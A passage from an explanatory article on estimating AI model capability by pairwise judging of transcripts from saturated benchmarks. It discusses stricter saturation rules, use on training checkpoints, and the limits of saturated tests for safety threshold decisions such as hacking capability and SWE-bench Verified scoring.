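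The main result also depends on what counts as saturated. In the main experiment, an item counted as saturated if just three reference models solved it, so weaker models and even some targets could still fail it. The researchers therefore tried stricter rules, the strictest of which required all the reference and target models to solve the item. The next table gives the error of pairwise judging as a share of the baseline's.

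| Subject | Three strongest references solve every item | All models solve every item |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| All subjects | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The stricter rule is closer to a test on which every model gets full marks. Under it, pairwise judging roughly halved the baseline's error instead of cutting it to a fifth, and in science it no longer helped. This is partly because the rule also moves easier items into the set that defines true ability. The researchers also point out that science answers are often short, which leaves less to compare, whereas two models can solve the same programming task in very different ways.

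### Would it work for checkpoints of one run?

The study didn't test this. Its targets were separate released models, mostly from different developers. Successive checkpoints of one model may be easier to compare in one respect. They share an architecture and much of their style, so fewer irrelevant differences could mislead the judge.

Checkpoints would also be harder to compare because neighbouring ones differ much less than models released months apart. In coding, where pairwise judging worked best, its typical error was 0.37 units of ability, more than a third of the average gain between the late-2025 and early-2026 models. Averaging over several checkpoints would reduce random errors, but not a consistent bias in the judge.

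The method also needs a model that writes out its work, so it would suit reinforcement learning better than early pretraining. But reinforcement learning can change how a model reasons, and the failure in early 2025 coincided with such a change. If a model started to reason differently halfway through a run, its estimated ability could stall or fall while its real ability rose.

A developer could check this at moderate cost by measuring a few checkpoints on a harder test, using some of them as references, and seeing whether the judge correctly predicts the results of the others. The researchers put the price of pairwise judging at $55 to $105 for each half-year's models. If the predictions are correct, the developer could run the harder test only occasionally and use transcripts from the saturated test in between.

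### Saturated tests in safety decisions

Evaluations also help identify models that need stronger safeguards. A low score on a test of a dangerous skill can suggest that a model is below a danger threshold, because a model that can't do an easier version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one. This argument no longer works once the model passes nearly every item.

Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards for any model that can do hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, but the longest tasks in its test take 8 hours. A model that can handle tasks of up to 10 hours and one that can handle tasks of up to 100 hours would both get full marks, so the score can't show whether a model needs the stronger safeguards. Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's longest hacking tasks, and METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for the same model. Both results give a minimum for the model's ability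 but no maximum.

A benchmark with faulty tests can be misleading even before it saturates. If models could pass only the sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified, their scores could not exceed 83.6%, so a safety policy that required action at 90% would never take effect. Leaked answers can cause the opposite error by making a model seem more capable than it is.

OpenAI connects its audit to such decisions. It describes tracking these capabilities as "an important part" of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. It concluded that a higher score on SWE-bench Verified was no longer good evidence that a model was better at practical programming. Besides moving to SWE-bench Pro, it pointed to GDPval, a set of tasks that professionals write privately and trained reviewers grade. OpenAI acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources but considers it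 increasingly necessary.

Transcripts from saturated tests can help measure capability, but they are better for raising concern than for removing it. If a judge estimates from them that a new model is far above its predecessors, that is a good reason to run harder tests before release. A low estimate is much weaker evidence, because the method's largest known error was underestimating a new kind of model. The method's stated uncertainty wouldn't have given enough warning of that error, because it is based on how well the method predicts the reference models and doesn't allow for a new model that works differently.

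Outside evaluators have a further problem if the developer doesn't share the model's reasoning. In cybersecurity, an important area for these decisions, removing the reasoning nearly quadrupled the error of pairwise judging. The method did succeed on models with hidden reasoning, but that test covered only coding. To estimate hacking ability this way, evaluators would need the full transcripts or new evidence that the method works without them.
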